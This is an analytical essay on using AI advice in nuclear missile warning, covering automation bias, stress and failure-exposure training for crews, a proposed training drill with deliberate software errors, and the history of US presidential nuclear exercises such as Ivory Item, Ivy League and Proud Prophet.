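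Using AI before a crisis avoids some of these problems. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, Leo Keay describes running hundreds of simulations of possible wars, including one over Taiwan in 2030. The aim is to explore how a conflict might escalate, not to predict whether it will. In the simulations, states tended to use nuclear weapons first when they were about to lose a regional war, not when their survival was at stake, and this use usually stayed limited.

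Keay says that exercises with people pointed to the same conclusion. This is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because the model had received doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames as background, and may partly have repeated ideas from that material. The method is still useful for finding possibilities that planners have missed. Staff have weeks to look for errors, and a strange scenario does little harm if it is wrong. The danger is that someone will treat the share of simulations that ended in nuclear war as the probability of nuclear war.

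During a missile warning, there would be almost no time for such checks. Payne's models averaged roughly 1,200 words for each side on each turn, which would take about five of the seven minutes in Blair's timeline to read. A summary would be quicker to read but would hide more of the reasoning, and Tao's experiment suggests that people may trust it too much if it has a good record.

Keay also argues that political responsibility and accountability can't be automated. This objection would apply even if an AI outperformed every human expert, since citizens can hold a president, but not a model, responsible for a war. A president could still take an AI's advice, but would need to be able to give reasons for a launch besides the software's recommendation. In the minutes available, an AI would therefore be more useful for pointing out something a person can quickly verify, such as a radar that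 has not yet reported, than for recommending whether to launch.

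## What training trials with crews and operators have achieved

A prompt to check whether a radar has reported helps only if an officer acts on it under pressure, perhaps after years in which the software was always right. Trainers have tried to build such habits in naval crews, police officers, novice pilots and operators of simulated plants. None of the trials below involved nuclear warning crews, and few tested whether the gains lasted, but they help to distinguish methods that change what people do from those that mainly change how they feel.

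### The Navy's programme after the *Vincennes*

After the *Stark* and *Vincennes* disasters, the US Office of Naval Research began the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme. According to McCarthy, Johnston and Paris in *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*, it aimed to find training principles that would reduce decision errors. Its main products were stress exposure training, guided team debriefs and redesigned displays.

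Driskell and Johnston's *Stress Exposure Training* describes a method with three phases. Trainees first learn what a crisis is likely to feel like, how it may affect their work and what they can do about it. They then practise specific skills, such as returning to a task after a distraction. Finally, they do the task itself in a simulator while trainers gradually add noise, time pressure and ambiguity. The increase is gradual because heavy stress at the start can interfere with learning and the training seems to work only if trainees have some success.

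One TADMUS computer lesson shows a supervisor in a ship's control room who loses a data feed, shouts at the crew and gets no useful answer. The lesson then repeats the scene with a supervisor who relaxes tense muscles, asks the crew what happened and learns that the feed's frequency has changed.

The debriefs taught teams to find their own mistakes. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith describe how an instructor replayed a simulated air attack, paused it at the difficult moments and asked team members how they had exchanged information, communicated, supported one another and taken the lead. After a second simulated attack, the officer playing the captain led the discussion, and team members had to recall specific examples of good and bad teamwork.

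In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) found in baseline tests that existing systems served even experienced officers poorly. Their prototype display brought together the important facts about each aircraft, ranked the most urgent aircraft, and showed the basis for treating each one as friendly, neutral or a threat.

The final TADMUS experiment tested training and displays together. In it, 96 naval officers in 16 teams of six defended a simulated ship in four half-hour scenarios (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2002, *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision*). Eight teams had the training, and their captains and tactical action officers also had the new displays. The other eight teams had neither. A rater who did not know which teams had trained scored the teams on their teamwork.

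| Teamwork skill | Trained teams' advantage, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Exchanging information | 2.0 |
| Communicating clearly | 1.6 |
| Leadership and initiative | 1.3 |
| Supporting one another | 0.9 (could be chance) |

These figures, which follow from the paper's test statistics, are very large, given that most training research counts an advantage of 0.8 as large. But the rater scored the same four skills that the debriefs had taught, so the trained teams knew what good teamwork was supposed to look like. The researchers also could not assign officers to the two conditions at random, and the trained teams spent two days on the experiment instead of one.

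The results for decisions are less clear. Johnston and colleagues report them as an efficiency score, which rises with the team's performance and falls with the workload each member reports. Captains and tactical action officers averaged 0.20 in the trained teams and −0.32 in the others. The other four members showed no such gain (−0.05 in the trained teams and 0.08 in the others). Johnston and colleagues conclude that the displays affected only the people who used them. However, everyone in a team received the same performance score, so only reported workload can explain why the captains and tactical action officers gained and their subordinates didn't. The displays may have made the work feel easier without improving anyone's decisions.

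Comparing two kinds of task is more informative, because each person's workload rating was the same for both. The trained teams' advantage was 0.27 in planning and carrying out a response, but only 0.11 in detecting and identifying aircraft. The package therefore seems to have helped less with identification, the task that went wrong on the *Vincennes* and that matters most to a nuclear warning officer. The scores covered only the teams' responses to military aircraft, so they do not show whether the training would make a crew less likely to shoot down an airliner.

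Trained teams also scored better on actions that were correct but late. Johnston and colleagues take this to mean that the teams deliberated for longer and performed better. They may be right, but the difference barely passed a lenient statistical test, and the analysis counted each team twice, once for its two commanders and once for everyone else. A nuclear warning team that became slower and more accurate would also use up minutes that the president might need.

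The full TADMUS training would have taken about 12.5 hours, too long for the officers' course, so the researchers cut it to about 5.5 hours: 2.5 hours of computer lessons on decisions, half an hour on teamwork, and 2.5 hours of simulated attacks with debriefs. They gave priority to decision-making and teamwork and left out the stress-management lessons, so this experiment is weak evidence for stress exposure training. The teams took their tests on the last day of training, and the paper reports no later test.

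### Practice under pressure

Better evidence on practising under stress comes from outside the Navy. *Pressure Training for Performance Domains* (Low, Sandercock and colleagues, 2020) combined 14 trials, ten in sport and four in policing, with 394 people in total. After removing one extreme result, Low and colleagues found that people who had practised under pressure performed 0.67 standard deviations better in a later high-pressure test, so the average person in the pressure groups would do better than about 75% of people in the comparison groups. Where a trial had more than one possible comparison group, they chose people who had practised the same skill without pressure, so extra practice is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

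Pressure training need not take long. *Facing the fear*, a review of pressure training for musicians, describes a trial in which 17 police officers had three one-hour shooting sessions. Some faced an opponent who fired back with painful soap cartridges, while the rest shot at cardboard targets. Afterwards, the officers who had trained against an opponent shot as well under fire as they did at cardboard, but the others still shot worse under fire. Low and colleagues found no clear sign across 14 trials that more sessions produced larger gains, though trials this few and small could easily miss a moderate difference.

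Some of the benefit can carry over from a simulator to the real task. In *Stress training improves performance during a stressful flight*, 30 people who had never flown learned basic skills in a flight simulator. Half of them, chosen at random, also learned ways to cope with stress and practised while enduring painful cold. This half later flew a real light aircraft more smoothly than the other half.

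Shooting and flying depend heavily on physical control, whereas a warning officer mainly has to judge evidence. Driskell and Johnston describe the experiment that comes closest to that kind of work, in which people made decisions at a computer under high stress. Those who knew beforehand how the stress would feel and what to do about it were less anxious and made fewer errors. Driskell and Johnston also cite a study in which calm practice improved people's decisions in calm conditions but not under time pressure. A crew that has only practised at its own pace may therefore be less prepared than its training scores suggest.

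Reducing anxiety does not necessarily improve performance. *Simulation and Training for Stress Environments* (Driskell and Mullen, 1995), a summary of several meta-analyses for the US Army, reports that relaxation training reliably reduces anxiety but that its effect on performance is unclear. Teaching people to see stress as helpful has a small effect on performance. *Effectiveness of stress arousal reappraisal and stress-is-enhancing mindset interventions on task performance* (Bosshard and Gomez, 2024) puts it at 0.23 standard deviations, about a third of the effect of pressure practice. Stress inoculation training, the clinical method behind stress exposure training, has a better record. *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, 1996) found that it reduced anxiety and improved performance under stress. The paper found no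 sign that the method needed highly experienced trainers, which would make it easier to offer at a warning centre.

Nobody can reproduce the stress of a real nuclear attack, so training has to work under kinds of stress that trainees have not met before. In *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?*, Driskell, Johnston and Salas tested whether it can. In one experiment, people trained under noise and then worked under time pressure, or the reverse. In another, they trained on one task and then did a different one. The benefits of training persisted in both experiments. This is encouraging, but the change from noise to time pressure is much smaller than the change from an exercise to a real attack. LaFollette, Frank and colleagues (2026) report that researchers still disagree about when trained skills carry over to new settings, partly because they define a "setting" differently.

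Driskell and Johnston describe an experiment in which people learned either to compare all their options systematically or to scan a few quickly and decide. The quick scanners did better on a realistic naval task, which makes sense for an officer tracking many aircraft with no time to analyse each one. Training nuclear warning crews to do the same would be risky. They have one event to judge, and a second sensor may soon report on it, so deciding early could mean deciding without the best evidence. A short list of checks would be a reasonable compromise because it is faster than a full analysis but still keeps the crew from settling on the first plausible answer.

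### How quickly training fades

Of the 14 trials that Low and colleagues combined, only one tested people again after a delay. Older research on memory gives a rough idea of how long the effects of training might last. Driskell and Mullen report that overlearning, which means continuing to practise after one can already do a task, helps people remember. The benefit disappears after about five or six weeks, so they recommend a refresher every three to four weeks.

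Physical skills last longer. In one study that Driskell and Johnston cite, soldiers who had overlearned how to take apart and reassemble a machine gun made 65% fewer errors eight weeks later than soldiers with ordinary training. A warning officer might therefore still operate the console perfectly after losing the habit of asking whether two reports came from the same sensor, and an inspector who tested only the console drill would not notice the loss.

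Software could make this worse by doing the checks that officers used to do themselves. Crews would lose practice in the skill they need when the software fails. It seems sensible to run some exercises with the software switched off, both to maintain the skill and to find out how much of it remains.

Driskell and Johnston warn that frequent drill can also lead people to keep giving a practised response after it has stopped being correct. It is worth drilling crews to check a second source automatically, but not to read a particular pattern as an attack, because the next attack or false alarm may look different.

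### Letting trainees see the software fail

Trainers have also tried to reduce automation bias by letting people experience a machine's mistakes during training. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this with engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. Students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and other readings, but they had to click to see each reading, and it disappeared after ten seconds.

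The students first spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. They then trained with the aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. All the students were told that the aid might fail and that they should check it. For one group it worked perfectly during training, while for the other it missed two of the ten faults. The main test lasted 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more, missed the thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

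| Error in the main test | Only told that the aid might fail | Saw it miss two faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

A verbal warning did little good. Eight in ten of the students who had only heard about failures overlooked the first one. After that, they did almost as well as the trained students, so they learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from training. The advantage of the training was that students experienced failures before the test, which matters a great deal in nuclear warning, where a crew might not get a second chance.

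The same training did not make students less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. They had learned that the aid might miss a fault, but not that it might misdiagnose one. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, false diagnoses during training made people check later diagnoses more carefully, but did not make them watch the system more closely when no alarm was showing. A warning crew would therefore need to practise with both missed launches and false alarms. If the software also estimates a missile's type or target, trainers should plant errors in those estimates too.

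These were small experiments with students, and the 80% and 18% each come from a group of only about ten people. The difference is probably too large to be due to chance, but its true size is uncertain. The students were also tested straight after the training, so nobody knows whether their caution would last through a few months of faultless work by the software. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey give some reason to hope it would, because they found in *Misuse of automation* that bad experiences with an aid had stronger effects than good ones. Like Tao, Bahner and colleagues did not test whether people who had seen a failure went on to reject good advice.

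### Instructions, colleagues and blame

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, meaning a failure to monitor the machine closely enough. It found both problems in experts and novices. These conclusions are compatible with the spacecraft results, in which exposure to failures greatly reduced one kind of error but did not eliminate it. About one student in five still overlooked the missed fault.

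The review found automation bias in teams as well as individuals. A second officer is a useful check only if they look at something different or reach a view separately. Two people reading the same label on the same screen may each assume that the other has verified it. TADMUS suggests that training can improve how a team exchanges information. Driskell and Johnston describe another experiment in which three-person teams lost sight of the group's task under stress. Teamwork training helped later teams stay focused on it and perform better. Neither experiment measured whether teams caught a machine's errors, so applying the results to AI warnings is an inference.

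Making officers accountable for their decisions might help or do harm, depending on what they expect to be blamed for. Amoroso and colleagues point out that someone who overrides a machine and is wrong will probably be blamed personally, whereas someone who follows bad advice can blame the machine. Agreeing with the software is therefore safer for an officer's career. Commanders could change this by judging officers on whether they checked the evidence and reported their doubts, not on whether they agreed with the machine.

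Armed forces have more power than most employers to shape how their people use machines. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that merely placing a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security, but that militaries can influence how it is used through testing, doctrine and rigorous training. Sometimes that may mean training people not to intervene. The US Navy's flight manual for the F/A-18 tells pilots to stay out of the loop during catapult launches from a carrier, because correcting the computer by hand makes a crash more likely. The Navy can be confident about this because its pilots have made so many launches, whereas nuclear warning software will never have a comparable record of real attacks.

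### Making people check, or commit to a view first

An interface can also encourage checking, for example by asking an officer to confirm the raw sensor reading before accepting the software's label. The spacecraft experiment gives some support for this. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings during the earlier, correct diagnoses, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But the students chose how much to check, so the careful ones may have understood the system better.

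About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis did so after opening every reading they needed to prove it wrong. A prompt to click through the data would not have helped these students. It would be better to ask officers a question they can answer only by using the data, such as "Which sensor reading, if any, is inconsistent with this label?"

Each check also uses up some of the time that the software saves. A one-minute call to a radar site, for instance, uses a third of the three minutes that Blair's timeline allows between detection and the first assessment. To save time, two officers could check different things at once, or the software could manage the workload without assessing the situation. In *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Tradeoffs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, 28 military personnel flew or fought through ten simulated missions, some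 with software that prompted them to switch tasks and let them divide tasks flexibly. They performed better for a given workload with the software, but this measure, like the TADMUS score, combines performance with how hard the work felt.

Asking officers to commit to a view before they see the software's is easier to justify by reasoning than by experiment. Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment used that order for everyone, so it could not show whether the order mattered. The benefit is clearest for a team, because four officers who each write down an estimate before seeing the software's label give their commander four separate readings of the evidence, when otherwise there might be only one. But committing early might make people stubborn, so the procedure should treat changes of mind as normal and record the reasons for them.

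### A training session for a warning team

These results suggest a session of about 90 minutes for a team of four officers. Nobody has tested the whole session, and some of its parts have stronger evidence than others.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing on stress, the sensors and the software's known faults | 10 minutes | Trials support telling people about stress; merely warning them about software did little |
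| Eight simulated events under growing time pressure | 40 minutes | Trials, mostly in sport, policing and flying |
| In each event, separate assessments before any AI output | Within the 40 | Inference |
| Then the AI's output, and a check against an outside source | Within the 40 | Mostly inference; operators who checked more caught more errors |
| A launch that the AI misses | One event | Trial with students |
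| A false launch that the AI reports | One event | Trial support for more checking, but not for better decisions |
| A correct warning that nobody wants to believe | One event | Inference |
| Replay and team debrief | 40 minutes | Trial support for teamwork, as part of the TADMUS package |

In the false launch, a satellite detects a bright heat source near a Russian missile field. Each officer has 45 seconds, without talking to the others, to enter the probability that it is a missile and name the observation that would most change that estimate. Suppose they enter 20%, 30%, 40% and 70%. The software then labels the source a missile, with 97% confidence. The officers may change their estimates if they give a reason. They can cite the software's confidence as a reason only if the software used data they haven't seen.

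One officer calls the satellite's ground station while another works out when a radar should be able to detect any missile. The most junior officer speaks first, before anyone senior can influence the discussion. A good report would tell the commander that one sensor has detected something, that the software used the same data, and that a radar could settle the question in six minutes. The heat source turns out to be sunlight on cloud.

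In the missed launch, the sensor feed shows a new track but the software raises no alarm. The trainer notes how long the crew takes to mention the track. This event should come at a quiet moment, because a crew already handling an alarm will be watching the screens anyway.

The correct but unwelcome warning comes soon after the false launch, while the officers are pleased to have spotted the software's error. Relations with Russia are calm, and the software reports two missiles from an unexpected part of the ocean. In this scenario the missiles are real, although most crews expect a very different kind of attack. To pass, the team must report the warning promptly, state its doubts and say what would confirm the warning, but it does not have to be certain. Tao's experiment had no event of this kind.

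In the debrief, the trainer replays these three events and compares the officers' first estimates with what they said after seeing the AI's output. The team can then see whether four different views became one as soon as the label appeared. The trainer should score accepted false warnings and dismissed correct warnings separately, and the score should also reflect how long each team takes.

Three features of the session could teach crews the wrong lesson. The AI is wrong in two of the eight events, far more often than anyone would accept in real warning software, so the trainer should finish by giving the real software's error rates. Attacks are also far more common in the exercise than in reality. If every session contained one false launch report and one correct but unwelcome report, crews would learn to look for the pattern, so some sessions should contain no errors and others several.

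A session every four weeks, in line with the research on overlearning, would take each officer about 20 hours a year. This schedule rests on a guess that a habit of questioning software fades as quickly as other mental skills. To find out, a military could assign crews at random to these sessions or to the same hours of ordinary drill, then plant an unannounced error in an exercise some weeks after the last session. About ten crews per group would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one among the engineering students. Detecting a fall in errors from 50% to 30% would take about 90 crews per group if each faced one test, which is probably more than any warning centre has. Testing each crew on many events over a year would reduce that number and show how long any gain lasts.

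## How national leaders are prepared for a nuclear decision

Some presidents may get only one briefing on nuclear war planning, whereas a warning officer on a four-weekly schedule would practise for about 20 hours a year. Stephen Schwartz, a researcher who has long followed the nuclear briefcase, describes the briefing in Truthout's *Trump Just Inherited Sole Authority to Launch Nuclear Weapons on a Whim*. Before the incoming president and vice-president take the oath, a military aide explains their nuclear responsibilities and how to pass an order to the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command.

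Some leaders have done more to prepare. The fullest public records of their preparation are about Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan, but censors have removed much of the detail.

### Carter's telephone drills

In early 1962, John F. Kennedy asked what he would have to say to the Pentagon's war room to launch an immediate strike, according to the Arms Control Association's *Presidents and the 'Nuclear Football'*. Carter's staff wrote in a December 1977 memo, which appears in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, that they had found the White House emergency procedures "neglected, rusty, and out of date". A 1974 policy had called for war planners and the president to consult each other repeatedly, but apparently they never had. The planners had spent years guessing what a president would need to know and put their guesses into a thick "Decision Handbook".

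Defense Secretary Harold Brown and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, responded with a series of telephone drills called Ivory Item, which the National Security Archive has reconstructed from declassified papers. Senior officials joined a secure conference call, and a duty officer talked them through the responses to a simulated missile attack. In one early drill, Brown could not get all the chiefs and commanders onto a secure line. In another, the duty officer did not call the White House switchboard at the start, and by the time Brown asked for Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, it was too late to include him. Staff also doubted whether the officers reading out the options could answer questions about the consequences.

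On 6 October 1977, Carter joined a drill that simulated a Soviet launch of land-based missiles at the United States. More than 20 people were on the line. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, recalled Carter asking how he could take advice from people he didn't know. The Archive thinks Carter probably ordered retaliation, but the released papers don't record his decision. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs told all participants to destroy any tapes and transcripts.

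That call led to several changes. Brzezinski cut the number of participants, and the Pentagon shortened the checklist and simplified the three prepared responses to a surprise attack. It also drew up a guide that set "decision time" against "strategic forces launched", presumably to show the effect of waiting. On 28 November, Carter and his senior advisers walked through several more drills. Carter wrote in his diary that the drills had taken eleven months to schedule and that no president had done this before, "which is unbelievable".

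The drills are good evidence that a leader who takes part will find faults that staff have missed, but not that Carter would have decided better in a real attack. The October scenario was also the easier kind. Brown's deputy told Carter that the planners had chosen land-based missiles to "give time for dialogue", since they allowed 17 minutes of warning, while submarine missiles allowed little more than five.

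Later scenarios were harder. In January 1978, Carter asked how vulnerable the warning satellites were, and the Joint Staff wrote two scenarios in which Soviet attacks cut the satellites' links to the ground. It is unclear whether Carter played them.

### What Reagan was told

Reagan received short briefings before his inauguration, and the assassination attempt in March 1981 may have delayed the rest. In November, he had three sessions in three days: a flight on the airborne command post, an explanation of the nuclear briefcase, and a run-through of a simulated missile attack conference at the Pentagon. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, his first full briefing on the war plan came on 26 February 1982, after 13 months in office. Richard Nixon had received his within days of taking office.

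Reagan's attendance at the November run-through complicates the common claim that only Carter has ever practised, though Reagan may only have watched. *Can Congress Require the President to be More Involved in Nuclear Drills?* (Pincus, 2021) reports that Sharon Weiner, who co-designed the Nuclear Biscuit simulation, told a Senate subcommittee in June 2021 that every president except Carter had sent a delegate. The Archive also leaves open whether any later president took part in a drill like Ivory Item. It is safer to say that Carter's is the only well-documented case.

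Reagan's briefing had another problem that practice alone might not have revealed. According to the outline, he could exclude certain targets, such as capital cities, from an attack. But Frank Miller, a former Pentagon official, says planners had defined "city" so that the strike would have destroyed those cities anyway. The outline also included an option to launch under attack, which the Archive says was not a real choice for the president at the time. A leader could rehearse perfectly and still give an order that didn't do what he intended. To catch this, someone would have to trace the simulated order to the individual targets and compare the result with what the leader had asked for.

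### Ivy League, 1982

Reagan's new national security adviser, William Clark, arranged the February briefing partly to prepare the president for Ivy League, a worldwide nuclear exercise held from 1 to 5 March 1982. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise IVY LEAGUE* (1981) shows that planners expected the president to take part. The exercise was to run in real time, without breaks, until after the nuclear attack. By February, however, the plan was for surrogates to play the leaders. In *Memorandum for the President*, Carlucci (1982) asked Reagan to support this plan and invited him to observe the launch decision for half an hour.

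In a war game during Ronald Reagan's presidency, William Rogers, a former secretary of state, played the president, and Richard Helms, a former CIA director, played the vice-president. The scenario is still classified, but the *Wall Street Journal* published an account of it soon afterwards. In the game, Soviet forces used chemical weapons against American troops, and Rogers responded with tactical nuclear weapons. On the fourth day, a huge Soviet strike killed the president in the White House, and the vice-president ordered a full nuclear attack. Reagan visited on the first day and saw a preview in which much of the map of the United States turned red. On the last day, he thanked the players by telephone from his ranch.

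The CIA's reviews are the most useful part of the record. The agency's executive director wrote that staff had passed unfiltered intelligence to the "exercise president", who was "inundated". Another reviewer complained that some players had sent messages to Moscow without considering who would read them. The Joint Chiefs called Ivy League a "no fault exercise", meaning that nobody would second-guess the players' basic decisions. This probably made it easier to recruit senior people, but it also gave players little feedback on the judgements that mattered most.

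### Proud Prophet, 1983

Proud Prophet was a much larger wargame that began in June 1983 and involved several hundred people. According to War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy* (2026), an article by Frank Jones of the US Army War College, Schelling proposed it and led the umpires. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, secretly made the final American decisions. Two stand-ins spoke for them, because Weinberger thought that players would act differently if they knew he was involved and that a leak might alarm Moscow.

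The game began with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital, followed by an invasion. When the Western defences began to fail, Weinberger ordered a few low-yield nuclear artillery strikes. The Soviet team did the same. Both sides used a hotline to explain what they were doing, but neither believed the other. The strikes spread to ports, bridges and air bases, and finally Weinberger ordered the general nuclear attack that NATO doctrine prescribed. About half a billion people died in the game.

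Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, says it made the Reagan administration more cautious in its thinking and rhetoric. He also says that Weinberger and Vessey rejected several ideas afterwards, including launch on warning and the early use of nuclear weapons. His claim about launch on warning is hard to accept as it stands, because the National Security Archive reports that Reagan gained a true option to launch under attack later in the 1980s. The two men may have lost faith in launching on warning without removing it from the plans. The game's effect on Reagan is also uncertain, because censors have cut most of the official report and it isn't known whether Weinberger ever briefed him on the game.

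Phillip Karber, who helped to create the game and spoke for Weinberger in it, concluded that American players had misunderstood Soviet doctrine. But Americans also played the Soviet side, using Soviet war plans as US experts understood them. So the game could show that two teams of Americans misread each other's signals, but not how Soviet leaders would have reacted.

### Later exercises and the 2021 law

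Later exercises tested the response to a single nuclear strike. In *The Bomb* (2020), the journalist Fred Kaplan describes two White House games from Barack Obama's presidency. In both, Russia invaded a Baltic state and fired a low-yield nuclear weapon at NATO forces. A group of deputies chose to respond with conventional weapons, while a group of cabinet-level officials chose a nuclear strike on Belarus. Obama did not play in either game. The different choices suggest that the advice a president hears may depend heavily on who is on the call. In February 2020, Defense Secretary Mark Esper played himself in an exercise at Strategic Command in which the United States simulated a limited nuclear response to a similar Russian strike.

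Weiner's testimony "shocked" the subcommittee's chairman, Senator Angus King. The House Armed Services Committee then proposed that every president be required to join a large nuclear command exercise in the first year of each term, as Pincus reports. Congress passed a much weaker law in December 2021. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, Strategic Command's annual exercise must include the Pentagon's top policy official and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The national security adviser is only "encouraged" to attend in even-numbered years, and the deputy adviser in odd ones. The president need only receive a briefing on the exercise once every four years, so a one-term president could meet the requirement without taking part in an exercise.

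### Russia and Britain

Russia's president plays a more visible part. Russia exercises its strategic nuclear forces in most years, usually in October, and Vladimir Putin has often supervised by video link. In October 2023, his defence minister told him that the forces would practise a massive nuclear strike in response to an enemy's nuclear strike, and crews then test-fired missiles. These exercises give Putin some familiarity with the command system and send a message to other governments. But the launches are planned, and the Kremlin's public accounts don't describe him practising how to judge an unexpected warning.

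A new British prime minister handwrites a letter to the commander of each of the country's four ballistic-missile submarines, with orders to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay sealed in a safe on board, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office. Writing them makes a leader think about retaliation calmly and in advance, which most of the American exercises did not do. But it does little to prepare a leader for a false alarm, because the letters matter only after an attack.

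### Why leaders rehearse so little

The records contain several reasons why presidents avoided exercises, though hardly any come from the presidents themselves. The most ordinary is lack of time, as Carter's eleven-month wait suggests. Dislike of the subject probably matters too. According to the National Security Archive, a senior officer told Carter's staff that Nixon had "avoided" the war plans and that Gerald Ford was "hardly enthusiastic".

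Secrecy makes practice less useful as well as less frequent. An enemy who learned what a president chose in a drill could use it to predict what the president would do in a war. Some of Reagan's advisers had privately wondered whether he would retaliate at all, and 20 people watching a drill might have learned the answer. Destroying the tapes helps keep a president's choices secret, but it also removes the best material for learning from the exercise. One possible compromise, drawn from Proud Prophet, is for a president to make the decisions privately and have a trusted stand-in announce them. A few cleared trainers could then keep a record of how the president reached each decision, even if they destroyed the record of the decision itself.

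Exercises can also alarm other countries. In November 1983, NATO practised its nuclear procedures in Able Archer 83, and some Soviet officials may have thought the exercise was cover for a real attack. Afterwards, according to The Week, the US national security adviser had to approve every significant American exercise. Domestic politics can change exercises too. The planners of Night Train 84 took the fighting out of the phase after the nuclear attack "due to political sensitivities", according to a Pentagon briefing that The Black Vault published as *Concepts & Objectives Brief*.

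None of this rules out a short, private session. A president can meet with four advisers for half an hour without moving any forces or listing the meeting on a public schedule.

### Whether practice makes launching routine

Practice might do leaders more harm than good if they only practise launching. Blair wrote for the Arms Control Association that the American response to a warning is close to the "rote enactment of a prepared script", in which everyone expects the president to authorise a strike. He said that exercises still included "jamming", or pressing the president for a quick decision. In some scenarios, the president may be briefed for only 30 seconds and have six minutes or less to decide. Blair was not neutral, as he campaigned against launch on warning, but General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, also said that the system was built to push a president towards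 launching before the first warhead arrived.

Carter's first drill fits this description fairly well. In the scenario, the attack was real, and at least two of the three prepared responses were large nuclear strikes. According to one unsourced account, the players in the Ivy League exercise applauded when Helms gave his order.

McKinney, an emergency manager who wrote to the *Washington Times* in November 2025, wants every president-elect to go through a full launch-under-attack exercise, because rehearsal "turns panic into muscle memory". That reasoning suits firefighters, who know that the fire is real. A president would first have to work out whether there was an attack, and muscle memory for choosing a strike could interfere with that judgement.

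Leaders should practise asking which sensors have reported. The question takes a few seconds and could prevent a war if the warning is false. They could also practise saying that they will wait for the radars to report, or that they will respond from submarines after any impact. Both are hard to say for the first time while a general is counting down the minutes. As in the session for warning teams, some drills should end with a false alarm and others with a real attack.

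A president who waits can still retaliate. If an enemy found out that a leader had practised refusing to launch, but could see that the leader understood this, it would have little reason to hope that a surprise attack would go unanswered. The risk of weakening deterrence is greater for a country whose forces might not survive a first strike.

### Who else needs practice

In the Ivy League exercise, the vice-president gave the final order because the president was dead, so training only the president would not have prepared the person who decided. A linked US exercise, Nine Lives, tested this problem by sending possible successors to secret locations. One of them, the health secretary Richard Schweiker, had served on the armed services committees of both houses of Congress, yet he had trouble understanding the war-plan briefing, according to the CIA officer with him. Successors may still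 be prepared very late. Alberto Gonzales stayed away from one of George W. Bush's speeches as the "designated survivor", the official who would take over if an attack killed everyone at the Capitol. In WHEC's *From Cabinet secretary to doomsday president*, he recalls a series of briefings that may have continued into the speech.

Advisers need practice in getting onto the call, and the president needs to know them. Carter complained about strangers on the line. That problem is easy to fix in peacetime by having the same few people attend every drill and naming deputies for when they can't be reached.

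The person who briefs the president may need the most training, because a 30-second summary leaves out nearly everything. In 1977, the duty officers could present the war plan, but it was less clear that they could explain what carrying it out would mean. Briefers should also practise being interrupted. Strategic Command trains strike advisers for its operations centre, and Daniel Post, who co-wrote *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*, used to run that training. A 2018 law, reproduced by CustomsMobile, ordered the Pentagon to draw up a plan for training and tracking officers in nuclear command and control.

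### Rehearsing with AI that fails

Recent ideas for training with faulty AI have mostly concerned operators and research groups. Based on his experiment, Tao recommended showing operators different kinds of AI failure, and Pogrebna and Paul gave their workshop groups AI-generated misinformation. A leader's drill could borrow from both, and from the 1978 scenarios in which the satellites' links failed. The illustrative drill below has three seven-minute events and nine minutes for discussion, so it would take the same half hour that Carlucci asked Reagan for.

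| AI output | Other evidence | What the leader practises | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: "attack, 97% confidence" | One satellite; radars can report in five minutes | Asking what the AI's confidence is based on, then waiting | False alarm |
| Conflicting: one program predicts an attack, another an exercise | Both used the same intelligence reports | Asking a person to explain the disagreement | Missile test |
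| Missing: the software fails during the briefing | Two radar sites report missiles by telephone | Deciding from spoken reports, with waiting as an option | Real attack |

The third event matters because staff who rely on software for summaries may not be able to brief without it. A fourth event could address the volume of intelligence reports that overwhelmed the "exercise president" in 1982. Software that filters them is an obvious remedy, so trainers could have it leave out one vital report and see whether anyone asks what is missing.

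A president could probably manage this drill a few times a year at most. If the research on overlearning applies, most of the benefit would fade within about six weeks. This is a reason to teach presidents very little, perhaps three questions printed at the top of the list of options, and to rely on advisers and briefers who practise every month to prompt them. The drill should therefore test the whole group, including whether an adviser speaks up when the president forgets to ask one of the questions.

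U.S. law already requires the head of Strategic Command to report, after each annual exercise, any deficiencies found in how senior leaders make decisions. Congress's defence committees must receive an unedited copy within 60 days. The report could also record the AI's errors and who noticed them.

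## What governments have promised about human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that they will keep people in control of their nuclear weapons, or that they support this principle. None of these statements requires that those people have any training, a minimum time to decide, or evidence besides a computer's output. Some statements cover only the decision to launch. Others also cover the information a leader receives beforehand, and only these could help protect against a convincing false alarm.

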